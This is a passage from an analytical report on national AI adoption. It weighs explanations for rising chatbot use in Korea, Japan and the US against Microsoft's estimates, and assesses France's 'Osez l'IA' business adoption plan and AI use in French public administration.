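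Frontier work in one country can also raise use elsewhere. According to 조, Microsoft found that open-weight models processed 75% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a third at the end of 2025. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. OpenRouter's customers compare prices and are not typical users, but the change is very large. The Decoder reports that use of DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. None of this foreign use counts toward China's AI Plus goals.

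### Why did Korean use rise so fast?

Microsoft attributes Korea's rise to government policy, better Korean-language ability in frontier models, and popular consumer features, according to Technology Magazine's *Microsoft*. The policies Microsoft credits are the AI Basic Act, a national strategy committee and $1.2 billion for AI education.

Policy is the weakest explanation for the rise in Korean AI use, because none of the government's measures gives office workers much reason to start using a chatbot. The Basic Act mainly regulates AI developers, and it took effect only in January 2026, when use was already rising quickly. The strategy committee dates from September 2025, and education spending takes years to change what adults do.

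Improvements in the models' language skills fit the timing better. Microsoft says ChatGPT use in Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which was much better in Korean. Japan had a similar experience. On a standard knowledge test in Japanese, OpenAI's models improved from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English narrowed from 20 points to 9. Use in Japan then grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 43% in Korea and 36% in Thailand.

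If Korean policy made a big difference, AI use should have grown much faster there than in neighbouring countries, but it grew only slightly faster in proportional terms. Japan is an imperfect comparison because it had new AI policies of its own, which Microsoft counts among the causes of growth there. Microsoft sells AI products, so it benefits if people believe that better models attract users.

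Language can't explain everything, since Americans had the best models in their own language from the start and still rank 21st. Income doesn't explain their rank either, because Americans are richer than the French or the Koreans. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) says that use spreads fastest where internet connections and digital infrastructure are strongest. This is surely true worldwide. In richer countries, 70% of people have basic digital skills and 28.8% use AI, compared with 48% and 16.2% in poorer ones. But Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates, so its method produces part of this relationship. The relationship also explains little about four countries where most people are online.

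### France's plan for companies

The French government launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") on July 1, 2025, the day after the first period in Microsoft's table ended. French use was already at 40.9%, the fifth highest in the world. Over the next nine months it grew by 17%, the same as in Germany and slightly less than in the United States. The plan had no visible effect on individual use, which is unsurprising because it was for companies.

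The French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025) has precise goals.

| Type of firm | Using AI at launch | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small firms | 8% | 50% |
| Small and mid-sized firms | 13% | 80% |
| Large groups | 53% | 100% |

These are the clearest adoption targets in any of the three countries, although the starting figures come from different surveys and the figure for smaller firms covers only ready-made AI products. The government promised 300 "ambassadors" to explain AI to businesses, a training platform, loan guarantees and subsidised visits from experts, who spend ten days working out where a company could use AI. It also aims to train 15 million people by 2030.

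The plan starts from a reasonable diagnosis. The economy minister wrote in its introduction that two in three employees might already be using generative AI daily, but few companies had adopted it in an organised way. Business owners didn't know what AI would do for them or where to begin, and 43% of small and mid-sized firms did no data analysis.

The support budget is small, however, at €200 million. France has more than 4 million very small firms, so raising the share that use AI from 8% to 50% means persuading about 1.7 million of them. If the state spent the whole budget on those 1.7 million firms, each would get less than €120. France may well reach 50%, because a plumber who writes quotes with a chatbot could count as a user, but most of the increase would come from cheap chatbots, not the plan. The goal for small and mid-sized firms is a better test of the plan, because these companies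 usually need more help and their AI use would have to rise by about 12 percentage points a year to get from 13% to 80% in five and a half years.

The French state has itself been slow to adopt AI. Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, an April 2026 report by three government inspectorates, found more than 140 AI products in central government, ranging from none to 74 per ministry. From 2023 to 2025 the ministries, the state's digital agency and the national employment service together committed about €54 million to AI.

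Some of the projects work well. One service that answers complaints and questions from the public cut its average reply time from 19 days to 3, and the town of Plaisir, near Paris, reduced its share of missed phone calls from 55% to 8%. But ministries build similar tools separately, and the state's general AI assistant was still in a trial for 10,000 people. Letier and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI tools their employers have not approved.
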